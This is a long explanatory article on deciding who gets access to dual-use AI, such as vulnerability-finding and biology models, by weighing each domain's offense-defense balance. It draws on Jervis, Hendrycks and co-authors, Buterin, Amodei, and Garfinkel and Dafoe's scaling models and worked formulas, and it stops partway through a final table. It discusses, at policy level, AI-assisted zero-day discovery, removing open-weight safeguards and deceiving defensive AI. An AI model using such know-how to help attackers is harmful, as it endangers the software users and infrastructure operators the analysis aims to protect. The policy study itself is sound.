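# Matching access to defensive AI to the offense-defense balance of each domain

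## The rule and where it comes from

Matching access to the offense-defense balance is a proposal for deciding who may use AI systems that help people protect themselves but could also help attackers do harm. Examples include a model that finds flaws in software and one that helps scientists study a virus. The proposal's supporters would give nearly everyone access to a system if defenders would benefit from it more than attackers, and would limit access to a few trusted holders if attackers would benefit more and the damage could be very large.

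The proposal responds to a gap in the common advice to put "defenders first" by giving them the best tools. That advice does not settle whether to restrict or release a tool that also helps attackers. For example, if a model finds security flaws in a program's code, the company that maintains the program can use the findings to repair it, and a criminal can use them to write an attack. Policy writers call this kind of technology dual-use. Restricting the model keeps it from the criminal, but also from defenders such as hospitals, small water utilities and volunteers who maintain free software. Releasing it makes it available to all of them, including the criminal.

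The allocation rule is an attempt to settle it, and it has three steps:

1. Judge the balance in the domain. A domain is a field of possible attack and defense, such as cybersecurity or biology.
2. Set access accordingly. Spread the capability widely where defense has the advantage, and keep it with few holders where attack does.
3. Revise access when the balance changes.

The offense-defense balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing one. A domain is offense-dominant if attackers get more for the same spending, and defense-dominant if defenders do. Diffusion means making a capability available to nearly everyone, and concentration means limiting it to a few selected holders. Many arrangements fall between the two. For example, a company can keep a model on its own servers, sell its answers to the public, and refuse some requests except from customers whose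 identity it has checked.

Diffusion goes furthest with an open-weight model. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves, and anyone can then download the model, modify it and run it on their own machines. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described the advantages in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks. Users can work on private data without sending it to a company, they can adapt the model to their own purposes, and nobody can withdraw or quietly change the service they rely on. The drawback is that the developer cannot recall copies that users have downloaded, and users can try to train away the safeguards.

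### From states to AI models

The idea of a balance between offense and defense comes from the study of war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis used it to explain why states that want only to be safe so often end up threatening each other. A state that arms for its own protection usually makes its neighbors less safe, so they arm too. Jervis argued that the severity of this problem depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. He expressed the advantage in terms of money, asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If it can spend less, all states can strengthen their defenses at once without much endangering one another.

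The permissive half of the allocation rule applies this result to AI. If defending takes fewer resources than attacking, there is little to fear from everyone having more capacity for both. But the AI case differs in two ways. In Jervis's account, states respond to a balance that they face, and nobody hands out the weapons, whereas the developer of an AI model (or a government that regulates the developer) can decide who gets the model. The option of allowing defensive weapons while discouraging offensive ones is also mostly unavailable for a dual-use model, because the same model that helps a defender find and fix a vulnerability can help an attacker find and exploit it. Decisions about access therefore have to depend mostly on the offense-defense balance.

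*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) states the rule for dual-use technology in general. According to a chart caption in the paper, such technology should spread widely and without restrictions if it is defense-dominant, but not if it is offense-dominant and catastrophic. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Their wider argument draws on arms control, through which states with little else in common have kept fissile material and chemical precursors away from terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes similar treatment for AI that could help build weapons of mass destruction.

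Because of the word "catastrophic," neither half of the caption covers a tool that favors attackers but can cause only ordinary losses, such as one that writes better scam emails. This version of the rule therefore depends on both the offense-defense balance and the size of the worst plausible attack, so a domain can be offense-dominant without calling for concentration. Shorter statements of the rule tend to leave out the size of the attack.

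### Who would restrict what

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in two areas. In biology, they say, cures and other countermeasures take longer to develop than the threats they counter. In critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, the problem is patch lag, the delay between the release of a software fix and its installation. Operators often cannot stop a plant to update it, or they depend on software whose maker has gone out of business, so known vulnerabilities can go unpatched for years or even decades. Hendrycks and colleagues exempt frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, so they do not claim that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity as a whole.

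They propose a limited form of concentration. They want an international agreement against publishing the weights of models that match an expert virologist, because no one could regain control of such a model once it was published. Researchers with a legitimate need could still get access to the dangerous functions after an identity check like the ones banks perform on new customers, and the company could revoke access after an attempt at misuse. They also oppose a government-led project to monopolise advanced AI, and they consider it implausible to secure model weights against a superpower's spies. They mainly want to exclude terrorists and small pariah states, for whom a public release would be the easiest source.

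Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, agrees with much of this view but does not state the allocation rule. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, starts with the people who might attack. He argues that, until now, the people able to make a biological weapon have mostly been highly trained and had careers to lose, while those who wanted to kill at random have mostly lacked the skill. A capable AI model could give the second group that skill. This argument for restriction does not depend on the average user, because one person acting on the motive would be enough, even if the motive is extremely rare.

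He then lists three responses: safeguards on the models themselves, government action that begins with transparency requirements, and defenses such as early detection, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines. He expects little from the defenses for now, because pathogens spread by themselves while the response has to be organised, so he still sees prevention as the "main line of defense". He allows that better technology could shift the balance, and wants AI to help with that. Amodei is more hopeful about cyberattacks, again because of both the worst case and the balance between offense and defense. They are much less likely to kill people on the scale of a biological attack, and there is "at least some hope" that defense could keep up, or even get ahead, with proper investment.

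Anthropic sells its models to the public but withholds help with biological weapons, by training the models to refuse and running a separate filter over their output. This restricts a function of the model, and most users never run into it. He should not be read as asking for AI to be held by only a few.

Buterin (2023) objects to the choice the rule offers. In *My techno-optimism*, he sorts technologies by whether they make it easier to attack others or to defend oneself, and he wants people to build more of the defensive kind. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Part of Buterin's case is political. He suggests that Switzerland could manage with a weak central government partly because its mountains made it hard to invade, while no such government arose on the open Eurasian steppe. He traces the essay's core idea to differential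 technology development, a proposal by global-risk researchers to speed up technologies that lower risk and hold back those that raise it. Unlike that proposal, which concerns which technologies people build, the allocation rule concerns who gets to use them.

A year later, Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, defined the programme as building technologies that move the balance toward defense without handing more power to central authorities. He applies both conditions in every domain he covers: physical defense, biology, computer security, and information, where people often cannot agree on who the attacker is. In biology, he therefore proposes to make defense easier with air filtering, ultraviolet light that disinfects rooms, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and open-source vaccines that local facilities could produce. He prefers this to leaving biology to a few trusted holders because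 he worries that a central authority can itself be the source of the danger.

The approach works well for an air filter, which is of almost no use to an attacker. It helps less with a general AI model that can serve either side, because someone still has to decide whether to publish the weights. Buterin takes up that case when he asks what regulation he would support if very powerful AI were only a few years away. His first choice is legal liability for the harm that AI causes. If that proved too weak, he would accept a mechanism able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. The cut would apply to everyone, including militaries. He can accept a severe limit as long as nobody chooses who is exempt. He also raised with 80,000 Hours the milder idea of exempting from regulation any model small enough to run on ordinary consumer hardware.

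A fourth group wants no restrictions. Hendrycks and colleagues, who reject this view as neither credible nor coherent, report that its advocates oppose mandatory testing for weapon-related abilities and controls on chip exports, and want American developers to keep publishing advanced weights. They expect controls to concentrate power, and believe AI is defense-dominant, so that even hostile users of open models pose no real threat. This position is compatible with the allocation rule. If defense has the advantage in every domain, the first step gives the same answer for each, and the second step leads to diffusion in all of them.

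The disagreement with Hendrycks and his co-authors is then largely about facts. One possible argument for the optimistic view is that honest users far outnumber attackers, so a tool that everyone has mostly helps defense. *Superintelligence Strategy* replies that an attacker on infrastructure needs only one overlooked flaw, while the defender has to find and close them all. Which consideration matters more probably depends on how quickly defenders can act on what the tool finds, and that differs greatly between a browser and a water plant. The disagreement with Buterin is of a different kind, because he could accept every judgment about biology in that paper and still reject the second step.

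### What the rule takes for granted

The rule is useful only if someone can tell which domains favor attack, and work that relies on such judgments already shows where they get difficult. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat frequently updated software differently from power grid software, although both belong to cybersecurity. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin admits that any sorting of technologies into offensive and defensive will be imperfect. He notes that nuclear weapons favor offense while nuclear power is neutral, and that a technology may play different roles over different periods. He does not think unclear cases at the edges defeat the principle, but they may be the ones that matter to someone deciding on a release.

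Dividing the domains more finely makes the judgments more accurate, but it relies more on a second assumption, that access can be set separately for each domain. A model good enough to find flaws in a browser can probably also read the control software of a pumping station. A company that runs the model on its own servers can try to separate the uses by filtering requests and checking who sends them. With open weights, the separation depends on safeguards that any downloader can try to remove, so publishing a model for one domain in effect publishes its capabilities in the others.

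The third step also assumes that people can correct a mistake once they notice it. A developer who has held back a harmless model can release it later, but one who has published a dangerous model can do very little. This is a reason to restrict access when in doubt, but not a decisive one, because restriction can also do harm that is hard to undo. Defenders go without the tool in the meantime, and Buterin fears that where attack is easy, someone will pose as the protector and stay in charge permanently. Restriction also may not last, since he estimates that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. If he is right, keeping a capability with a few holders gives defenders about five years to change the balance.

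## How the balance is measured and what changes it

Jervis asked how many dollars of defense it takes to offset a dollar of attack, and the first step of the allocation rule relies on a similar measurement. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that the answer can depend on how much the two sides spend. Even with the same weapons and terrain, attack can have the advantage when both sides spend little and lose it when both spend a lot.

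### From a ratio to a function

They start with three quantities: the attacker's investment A, the defender's investment D, and a measure S of how far the attack succeeds. A function F gives the success that the attacker can expect from any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Economists call this a contest success function, and it does not specify the units of investment or success. Investment can mean dollars, capabilities such as armored divisions, or whatever each side gives up to fight. Success can mean the area an invader captures, the value of that area, or simply whether the invasion succeeds. The balance has no defined value until an analyst chooses these measures and specifies the attacker's objective, the form of conflict and the two parties. One domain can therefore contain many balances, which is why some critics doubt that anyone can classify a domain as a whole.

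An earlier, simpler definition, from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, is the ratio of attacker to defender investment needed for the attacker to win. If it takes $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. But this implies that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million, and that every attack either succeeds completely or fails. Neither has to be true, and the second assumption poorly describes cyberattacks on a country's infrastructure.

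Garfinkel and Dafoe replace the single ratio with a "ratio-for-success":

R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

Here S* is a chosen level of success, and the denominator is the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect to reach it. A larger value means an easier attack. Suppose a defender has spent $10 million. If the attacker can reach S* with $5 million, the value is 2, and if it needs $20 million, the value is 0.5. A companion measure fixes the ratio between the two budgets (equal spending, for example) and gives the success the attacker can then expect. The two measures usually move together. Both leave out the advantage of striking first, which Jervis counted as part of the balance but later writers treat separately.

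In both measures the balance depends on D, so it can change as D grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a defender who can afford to wall off only half of a border. The wall helps little, because the attacker goes through the other half. Doubling the budget closes the border, which makes the defense much more than twice as hard to overcome. Their historical example is the Maginot Line, which France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. France did not extend the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German invasion plan depended on that gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. This is a guess about one war, and nobody knows how France would have spent the extra money, but the argument about the wall does not depend on it.

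### Gaps first, saturation later

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term OD-scaling, short for offensive-then-defensive scaling, for cases where more investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. Two effects produce this pattern. At low levels of investment, the defender leaves many places thinly covered, and a stronger attacker can do more with the gaps, which they call gap exploitation. At high levels, the defender closes the gaps by covering nearly everything, which they call defensive saturation.

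Their model of a ground invasion shows both. In one version, an attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. It can fit at most one unit of force at each point and needs more than twice the defender's strength there to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can. With one unit on each side, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point and, by their formula, 0.8 units break through. With two units each, 1.2 break through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at each point, the attacker can bring at most twice that to any point, and nothing gets through.

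They model software in the same way. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix it do not. Suppose that a system has N flaws, and that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is then

E[S] = min{N, A} · (N − min{N, D}) / N

The number of zero-days the attacker gets is the number of flaws the attacker has found multiplied by the share of flaws the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws, the attacker gets an average of 0.9 zero-days when each side puts in one unit of effort, 2.5 when each puts in five, and none when each puts in ten.

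The ratio-for-success also rises and then falls. An attacker who wants one zero-day needs about 1.1 units against a defender who spends one, so the ratio is 0.9. Against a defender who spends five, the attacker needs only two, and the ratio rises to 2.5. It falls back to 0.9 when the defender spends nine, and beyond that no amount of effort by the attacker is enough. An analyst could therefore call the same software easy or hard to attack, depending on how thoroughly its makers have searched it for vulnerabilities.

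The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that effort yields discoveries at a constant rate. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern remains when they allow for overlapping discoveries or diminishing returns. The security researcher Eric Rescorla had earlier argued that searching for flaws protects almost nobody, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders. In the model, his argument holds when both sides search little but fails once the defender has searched most of the code.

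AI affects the balance by changing the size of A and D. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways technology can change a balance: it can create a new form of conflict, change how an existing one works, or change how much each side effectively invests in it. They think analysts have neglected the third, and that it will matter more as conflict becomes automated, because software costs so little to copy. A tool that makes searching for flaws ten times cheaper has the same effect as a tenfold increase in investment, if investment is measured in capability rather than dollars. On this reading, better tools on both sides would help attackers at first and, if the tools become good enough, eventually help defenders.

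### Where the pattern may fail

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling:

- When the defender fully covers a point, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender at one or more points.
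- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

They doubt that the second condition holds for missile defense. In their example, a warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. If the defender divides its D interceptors evenly among A missiles, the expected number of hits is Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A). When D equals A, expected hits rise in proportion to the number of missiles. If P is 0.8 and Q is 0.5, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one expected hit, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten.

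Saturation would require enough interceptors to form a wall around the ship. A ship can carry only so many, and they would obstruct and destroy one another long before they formed a wall. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that growth on both sides probably favors attack throughout. They are less sure about drone swarms, since defending drones could hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so anyone applying their software result to biology should first establish what full coverage would mean there.

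The first condition can fail too. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model of cybersecurity in which each unit of defensive AI becomes less effective as the attacker's AI adapts to it. An attacker who can study a deployed defense can invest in defeating it specifically. This is probably a bigger problem for network monitoring, where attackers can learn to look like ordinary users, than for repaired code, where the flaw is gone. The conditions may therefore hold for one part of cybersecurity and fail for another.

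### A worked example

The following is a simplified illustration and not Garfinkel and Dafoe's own. A program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender search for them independently and with equal effort x, and each finds a share

p = 1 − e^(−x)

This builds in diminishing returns. One unit of effort finds 63 percent of the flaws, and a second unit finds 63 percent of those that remain. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the number of flaws that the attacker knows and that remain unfixed is

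100 · p · (1 − p)

At x = 0.1, each side finds about a tenth of the flaws, mostly different ones, so the attacker has 8.6 to use. That number peaks at 25 at x of about 0.69, when each side has found half. At x = 3, each side has found 95 percent, and the attacker has 4.7 to use.

For a decision about access, the direction of change matters more than the current number of usable flaws. At x = 0.1 the program looks fairly safe, with fewer than nine usable flaws, but giving everyone a somewhat better tool would make it less safe. At x = 1 the attacker has 23 usable flaws, and the same kind of improvement would make the program safer. The size of the improvement also matters. A jump from 0.1 to 3 leaves the attacker with fewer flaws than before, while a series of small steps would pass through the peak.

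Who gets the tool also matters. The number of flaws the attacker can use falls from 8.6 to 4.8 if only the defender's effort rises from 0.1 to 0.69, but it rises to 25 if both sides' effort increases by that amount. So before the peak, there is a case for giving defenders a tool first, even in a domain where general access would eventually be better.

Some people who work on software think the attacker's advantage has already peaked, at least for well-examined code. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes fixing 271 flaws in the Firefox browser that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, helped find. Mozilla says attackers have had the advantage until now because the code was too large to defend completely with the tools available. It now argues that the defects are finite and that it can find them all. Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* makes the same argument in terms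 of sampling. It argues that when attackers and defenders each examine only a small part of the code, they seldom find the same flaws, which benefits the attacker, and that AI makes dense sampling possible for the first time.

Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. Two sides that had each found that share would be past the peak in the worked example, which is at 50 percent. But a long list of discoveries does not by itself show how many flaws remain, and Chauvin acknowledges that some kinds of flaws, such as errors that depend on the exact timing of two operations, are hard to see by reading code.

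The example also assumes that the number of flaws stays constant, but real programs keep changing. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders find most of the flaws and do so faster than programmers add new ones. Mozilla's developers worry in a footnote that code written with AI could become too complex for people to understand, and that its bugs could become harder to find at least as fast as the tools improve. Chauvin is more optimistic about new code because developers can search it for flaws before they release it.

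### When fixes do not reach everyone

The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, but on a condition. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, assumed that defenders can repair the flaws and get the repairs to users quickly. The example can include this condition. Let c be the share of systems that a fix reaches before the attacker strikes. On an average system, the number of flaws that the attacker knows and that are still open is now

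100 · p · (1 − c · p)

| Effort on each side (x) | Fixes reach all systems (c = 1) | Fixes reach 80% (c = 0.8) | Fixes reach half (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| 0.69 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 37.4 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 22.8 | 49.9 |
| Without limit | 0 | 20 | 50 |

The number stops rising when p reaches 1/(2c). If c is one half or less, that point is at or beyond p = 1, so the number never starts to fall, and more effort on both sides always helps the attacker, however good the tools become. If c is 0.8, improvements past the peak favor defense, but the defender still ends up worse off than at the start, because the number falls only to 20, more than twice its value at x = 0.1.

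The average combines two groups of systems with different outcomes. On systems that receive every fix, the attacker has 100 · p · (1 − p) usable flaws, a number that eventually falls toward zero as search improves. The attacker has 100 · p usable flaws on systems that receive no fixes, so every improvement in search adds to the total. This is why Hendrycks and his co-authors can reasonably treat a browser and a power grid differently even if the same model searches the code of both.

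Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, raise a similar objection to Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. They accept it for large technology companies, which invest heavily in security and can act on what they learn. But reasoning from scaling depends on defenders responding to a growing threat, and many organisations do not. They run old software with few security staff, and have got away with it partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone cite a British government finding that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. This makes a low c plausible for part of the economy, although the figure cannot be used as a value for c because it counts policies, not systems.

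*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models discovery and repair as separate tasks, with new flaws that keep arriving and each attract attackers. In simulations with a fixed defensive budget, a balanced split between the two tasks kept the expected number of exploits lowest. It also let the defense withstand a faster inflow of attackers before the number of exploits grew without limit. If the same holds outside the model, an organisation that cannot install the updates it already has would gain little from a better tool for finding flaws.

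In practice, attackers decide how hard to try after seeing the defenses, rather than simply matching the defender's effort as assumed so far. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender first commits to a rate of searching and a rate of repair, and the attacker then chooses its effort. The two race to find a flaw, and if the attacker wins, the system stays compromised until the defender repairs it. If the defender searches better, the attacker may at first try harder so that it still finds a flaw first. The attacker gives up only when the product of the defender's rates of discovery and repair passes a threshold, so slow repair can undo much of the gain from fast searching.

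### Whether both sides find the same flaws

The worked example and Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model both assume that the two sides search independently. If they tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better at every level of effort. Suppose the defender now finds half of the flaws that only the attacker would have found. With full patching, the peak falls from 25 to 12.5 but still occurs at the same level of effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might increase this overlap, perhaps enough to cancel the attacker's early advantage, and said that judging this would require data on the tools.

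Some evidence comes from the bug reports sent to maintainers of free software. Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's security list, said reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day within about two years. Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that duplicate reports now arrived daily from different people using slightly different tools, which had never happened before. Slashdot, a technology news site, quoted Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, complaining of "enormous duplication". According to the kernel's new documentation, bugs found with AI surface with several researchers at once, often on the same day. Bagnall (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that maybe a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a program for sharing files across networks, are reported more than once.

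All of these duplicates come from people who report what they find, so they show overlap only among defenders. They make it likely that an attacker who runs the same tool on the same code would find many of the same flaws, but an attacker can search elsewhere. Chauvin notes that this already happens with fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Attackers look for the parts of a program that defenders have not fuzzed.

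An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how much the search method can matter. Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects in two ways. In one, independent copies of the model each examined an assigned part of the code, and together they found 21 flaws. In the other, 45 copies chose where to look and shared their findings on a forum. They found 266 flaws using about four times as much computation, and roughly half of those flaws were outside the areas assigned to the independent copies. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets.

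The experiment did not involve attackers, but if defenders had run the wide search and attackers the narrow one, the attackers would have had nine flaws that the defenders did not know about. With the roles reversed, the attackers would have had 254. Using the same model as attackers therefore produces the overlap that protects defenders only if the defenders also search at least as widely.

### What publishing a piece of knowledge changes

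Developers and scientists usually have to decide whether to publish something they have made, which is a narrower question than whether a whole domain favors offense or defense. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, therefore ask whether publication would do more to help people misuse the knowledge or to help others stop them. The answer depends partly on the state of the domain, but also on whether each side already has the knowledge and can use it.

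Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and at first released only in part, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. Critics of this decision borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Two master's students built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the critics' arguments might hold for software flaws but not for AI, and set out factors that would determine whether the arguments applied.

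The first is whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. If so, publication adds little. Shevlane and Dafoe reject one popular form of this argument, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned this way, nobody would hold anything back, so they want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt. They also warn against looking only at the most capable attackers, because many weaker groups might need the publication even if a state's intelligence service may not.

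Duplicate reports also affect this factor. One participant in the mailing-list discussion that Bagnall joined concluded that maintainers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. If so, keeping the flaw secret while preparing a fix protects users less than it used to. The conclusion is strongest for flaws that widely available tools can find, and much weaker for those that only a restricted model has found.

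A second factor is how well each side can use what it learns. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and further skills. The attackers who gain most are therefore the moderately capable ones, who can apply the knowledge but not discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and where it falls depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that could not quite have reached it themselves, working code helps less skilled groups, and model weights help those that could not afford to train the model.

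Knowledge made for defense can also help attackers. The design of a detection system shows what an attacker has to avoid. A software patch reveals the flaw it fixes to anyone who compares the old code with the new, and Bagnall points out that language models make it easier to turn a patch into an attack. He concludes that getting everyone to install a fix at the same time has become more important, at least against opportunistic attackers with little skill.

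Publication can help defenders by alerting them to a problem or giving them ideas for solving it, unless they already knew. It helps more if it brings new people to work on the problem, but their work can succeed only if a solution exists. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a small change would remove the weakness or whether it is inherent to the system, whether defenders can detect an attack, and whether detection would be enough to stop it. They also consider how hard it is to spread the solution. The owner of a website can repair it for all users at once, but a solution that requires millions of people to replace equipment or change their habits may never be put in place.

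Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws on their own. This makes a reasonable case for publishing a flaw after the software's maker has had time to prepare a fix. The case is weaker for software that nobody updates, as in the worked example when c is low.

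Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with several fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key that fits one of its locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Owners could not patch the flaw and would have had to replace their locks one building at a time. There was also no cheap defense against drone attacks on airports and oil facilities, because a drone can approach many different points from many directions.

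Whether to publish research on pathogens depends on the disease. Research that shows how to make a new virus has little defensive value if nobody can develop a vaccine, and they note that there is still none for HIV. If scientists could develop an effective treatment in reasonable time, this would count in favor of publication. Their clearest case against publication is research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Publishing centrifuge designs would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping anyone build better shelters.

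They place much AI research closer to these fields than to software, because AI that imitates people tends to exploit social habits, which are harder to change than code. In one case they cite, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The weakness was that people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Detection may not help much either. It could require surveillance of ordinary calls, and the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles which had passed one round of filtering were harder to detect.

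Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would, on balance, reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They had in mind mostly text and voice generation. Their factors may be more favorable to publishing a model that finds software flaws, because its defensive benefit comes through patches, provided that the patches arrive. They also consider only deliberate misuse and its prevention, so a publication that makes attacks somewhat easier may still be worthwhile for its benefits to science or the economy.

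## Cybersecurity: who gains more from the same AI

AI could help defenders more with some cybersecurity tasks and attackers more with others. Cybersecurity looks like the domain where wide access should work best, because software makers can patch the flaws they find. But attackers also steal passwords, trick employees and move from machine to machine inside a network, and defenders also watch for intruders and recover from damage.

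### What AI changes for each side

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected nine arguments that defense has the advantage in cybersecurity and nine that offense does, then asked how AI might affect each one (*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, 2025). He concluded that the domain is too varied for a single answer, and he called his assessments preliminary and uncertain.

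Defenders' most important advantage is probably control over their own networks. They decide which software to run, how to configure it and what to leave disconnected. Large companies have experts who do this well, but most organisations do not. Lohn expects that if AI with expert skills became widely available, every organisation could protect itself about as well as the best-defended large companies do. Small organisations might even become harder targets than large ones, because they have less to defend. This is a strong argument for wide access, since the organisations with the most to gain are unlikely to be included if access is limited to trusted holders.

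People in the field commonly believe that the best attackers will get into any target given enough time. If so, expert AI attackers would often beat expert AI defenders. Lohn replies that this depends on a large supply of undiscovered flaws and techniques. Defenders working at the scale AI allows might find and fix most of the flaws, or switch to designs that are in some cases provably secure.

Defenders can also observe almost anything on their own networks, but they throw away much of the data because there is too much for people to examine. AI that reliably investigated alerts would greatly help an organisation that cannot pay staff to keep watch around the clock. However, attackers can deceive AI systems, and Lohn notes that more capable systems have historically offered more ways to do so.

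Defenders also have an advantage in computing power because they can run a large model on their own machines. An intruder has to run a small model on the victim's computers or send data out to a larger one, and either could reveal the intrusion. For example, a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, but an intruder would risk detection by scanning it in place or copying it out. This advantage does not extend to open-source code, which attackers can search on their own machines.

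Defenders benefit from the time attacks take, and AI could reduce that advantage. If AI cut attackers' preparation from months to days, defenders would have less warning, even if their own work sped up by more than the attackers' did. The attackers' gain may be small, however, because some stages of an intrusion can't start until others finish, so one slow stage can delay the whole campaign.

Attackers can fail repeatedly and need only one campaign to succeed. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that blocks a million attack methods and a weaker offensive AI that finds a thousand. As in the flaw-search example, the attacker can still succeed if even one of its thousand methods is not among the million that the defender blocks.

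Defenders also have to keep their systems running, so they cannot restart them constantly. A bad update can do serious harm, as in 2024, when one from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. Defenders may also need approval to buy a tool or wipe a computer, and when approval is the slowest step, faster technology benefits attackers more. But Lohn thinks defenders may have more room to improve. Attackers already exploit newly disclosed flaws very quickly, while many organisations install patches much more slowly than they need to.

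AI leaves some of the 18 arguments mostly unchanged, such as the argument that hacking is illegal for nearly everyone except states engaged in espionage. Where AI does help defense, an organisation usually has to adopt a tool, give it authority and act on what it finds. Attackers have to adopt AI too, but a few capable groups that do so can threaten every organisation that has not.

### Why defense might gain more

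In *Deception and Detection*, Maschmeyer (2025) argues that automation favors defense because the two sides need different skills. Attackers have to deceive creatively, which he says AI models struggle with, while defenders have to recognize patterns, which the models do very well. He expects states that invest in automating defense to gain a growing advantage over those that put offense first. The argument works best for organizations that monitor their networks, because an intruder has much less need for deception on a network that nobody watches.

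Many people worry that AI will greatly increase the number of cyberattacks. Worms (self-spreading programs) and botnets (groups of hijacked computers) already attack in huge numbers, but they repeat the same technique, so a target that stops one attempt usually stops them all. AI agents could make every attempt different. Lohn (2026) modeled this case in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*.

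In the basic version, an attacker has to get past n defenses, such as a firewall, a password and an antivirus program. Each one fails against a given attack with probability p, independently of the others. The chance L that at least one of N attacks gets through is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

When the chance of a breach, L, is small, the number of attacks that n defenses can face at that risk is roughly N = L / p^n, where p is the chance that each defense fails against an attack. With ten defenses and five attacks, each defense can fail 43 percent of the time and the chance of a breach is still only one in a thousand. Each further defense of this quality allows about 2.3 times as many attacks at the same risk, so 17 more would offset a millionfold increase in attacks.

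A harder version lets attackers learn. Once an attacker breaks a defense, it stays broken for that attacker, but every failed attempt carries a chance d of detection. After detecting an attacker, the defender repairs everything that the attacker had broken. Attackers do not share what they learn. Breaking all n defenses takes an average of n(1 − p)/p failed attempts, so with M attackers the chance of at least one breach is

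L = 1 − (1 − (1 − d)^(n(1−p)/p))^M

Lohn gives an example with 100,000 attackers and 15 defenses, where each attempt has a 5 percent chance of breaking a defense and defenders have a 5 percent chance of detecting it. The chance of a breach is below 5 percent. Doubling the detection rate reduces that chance to about one in a hundred million.

These numbers are too optimistic if each attempt succeeds or fails at random. The formula assumes that every attacker makes the average number of failed attempts, 285 in the example, but with random outcomes many of the 100,000 attackers will need far fewer and so face fewer chances of detection. The probability of getting past one defense undetected is then p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)), which is 51 percent rather than 38 percent. The table compares the two assumptions for the same 100,000 attackers. The right-hand column is a recalculation and does not come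 from Lohn.

| Number of defenses | Chance of a breach if every attacker needs the average number of attempts | Chance of a breach if the number of attempts varies at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
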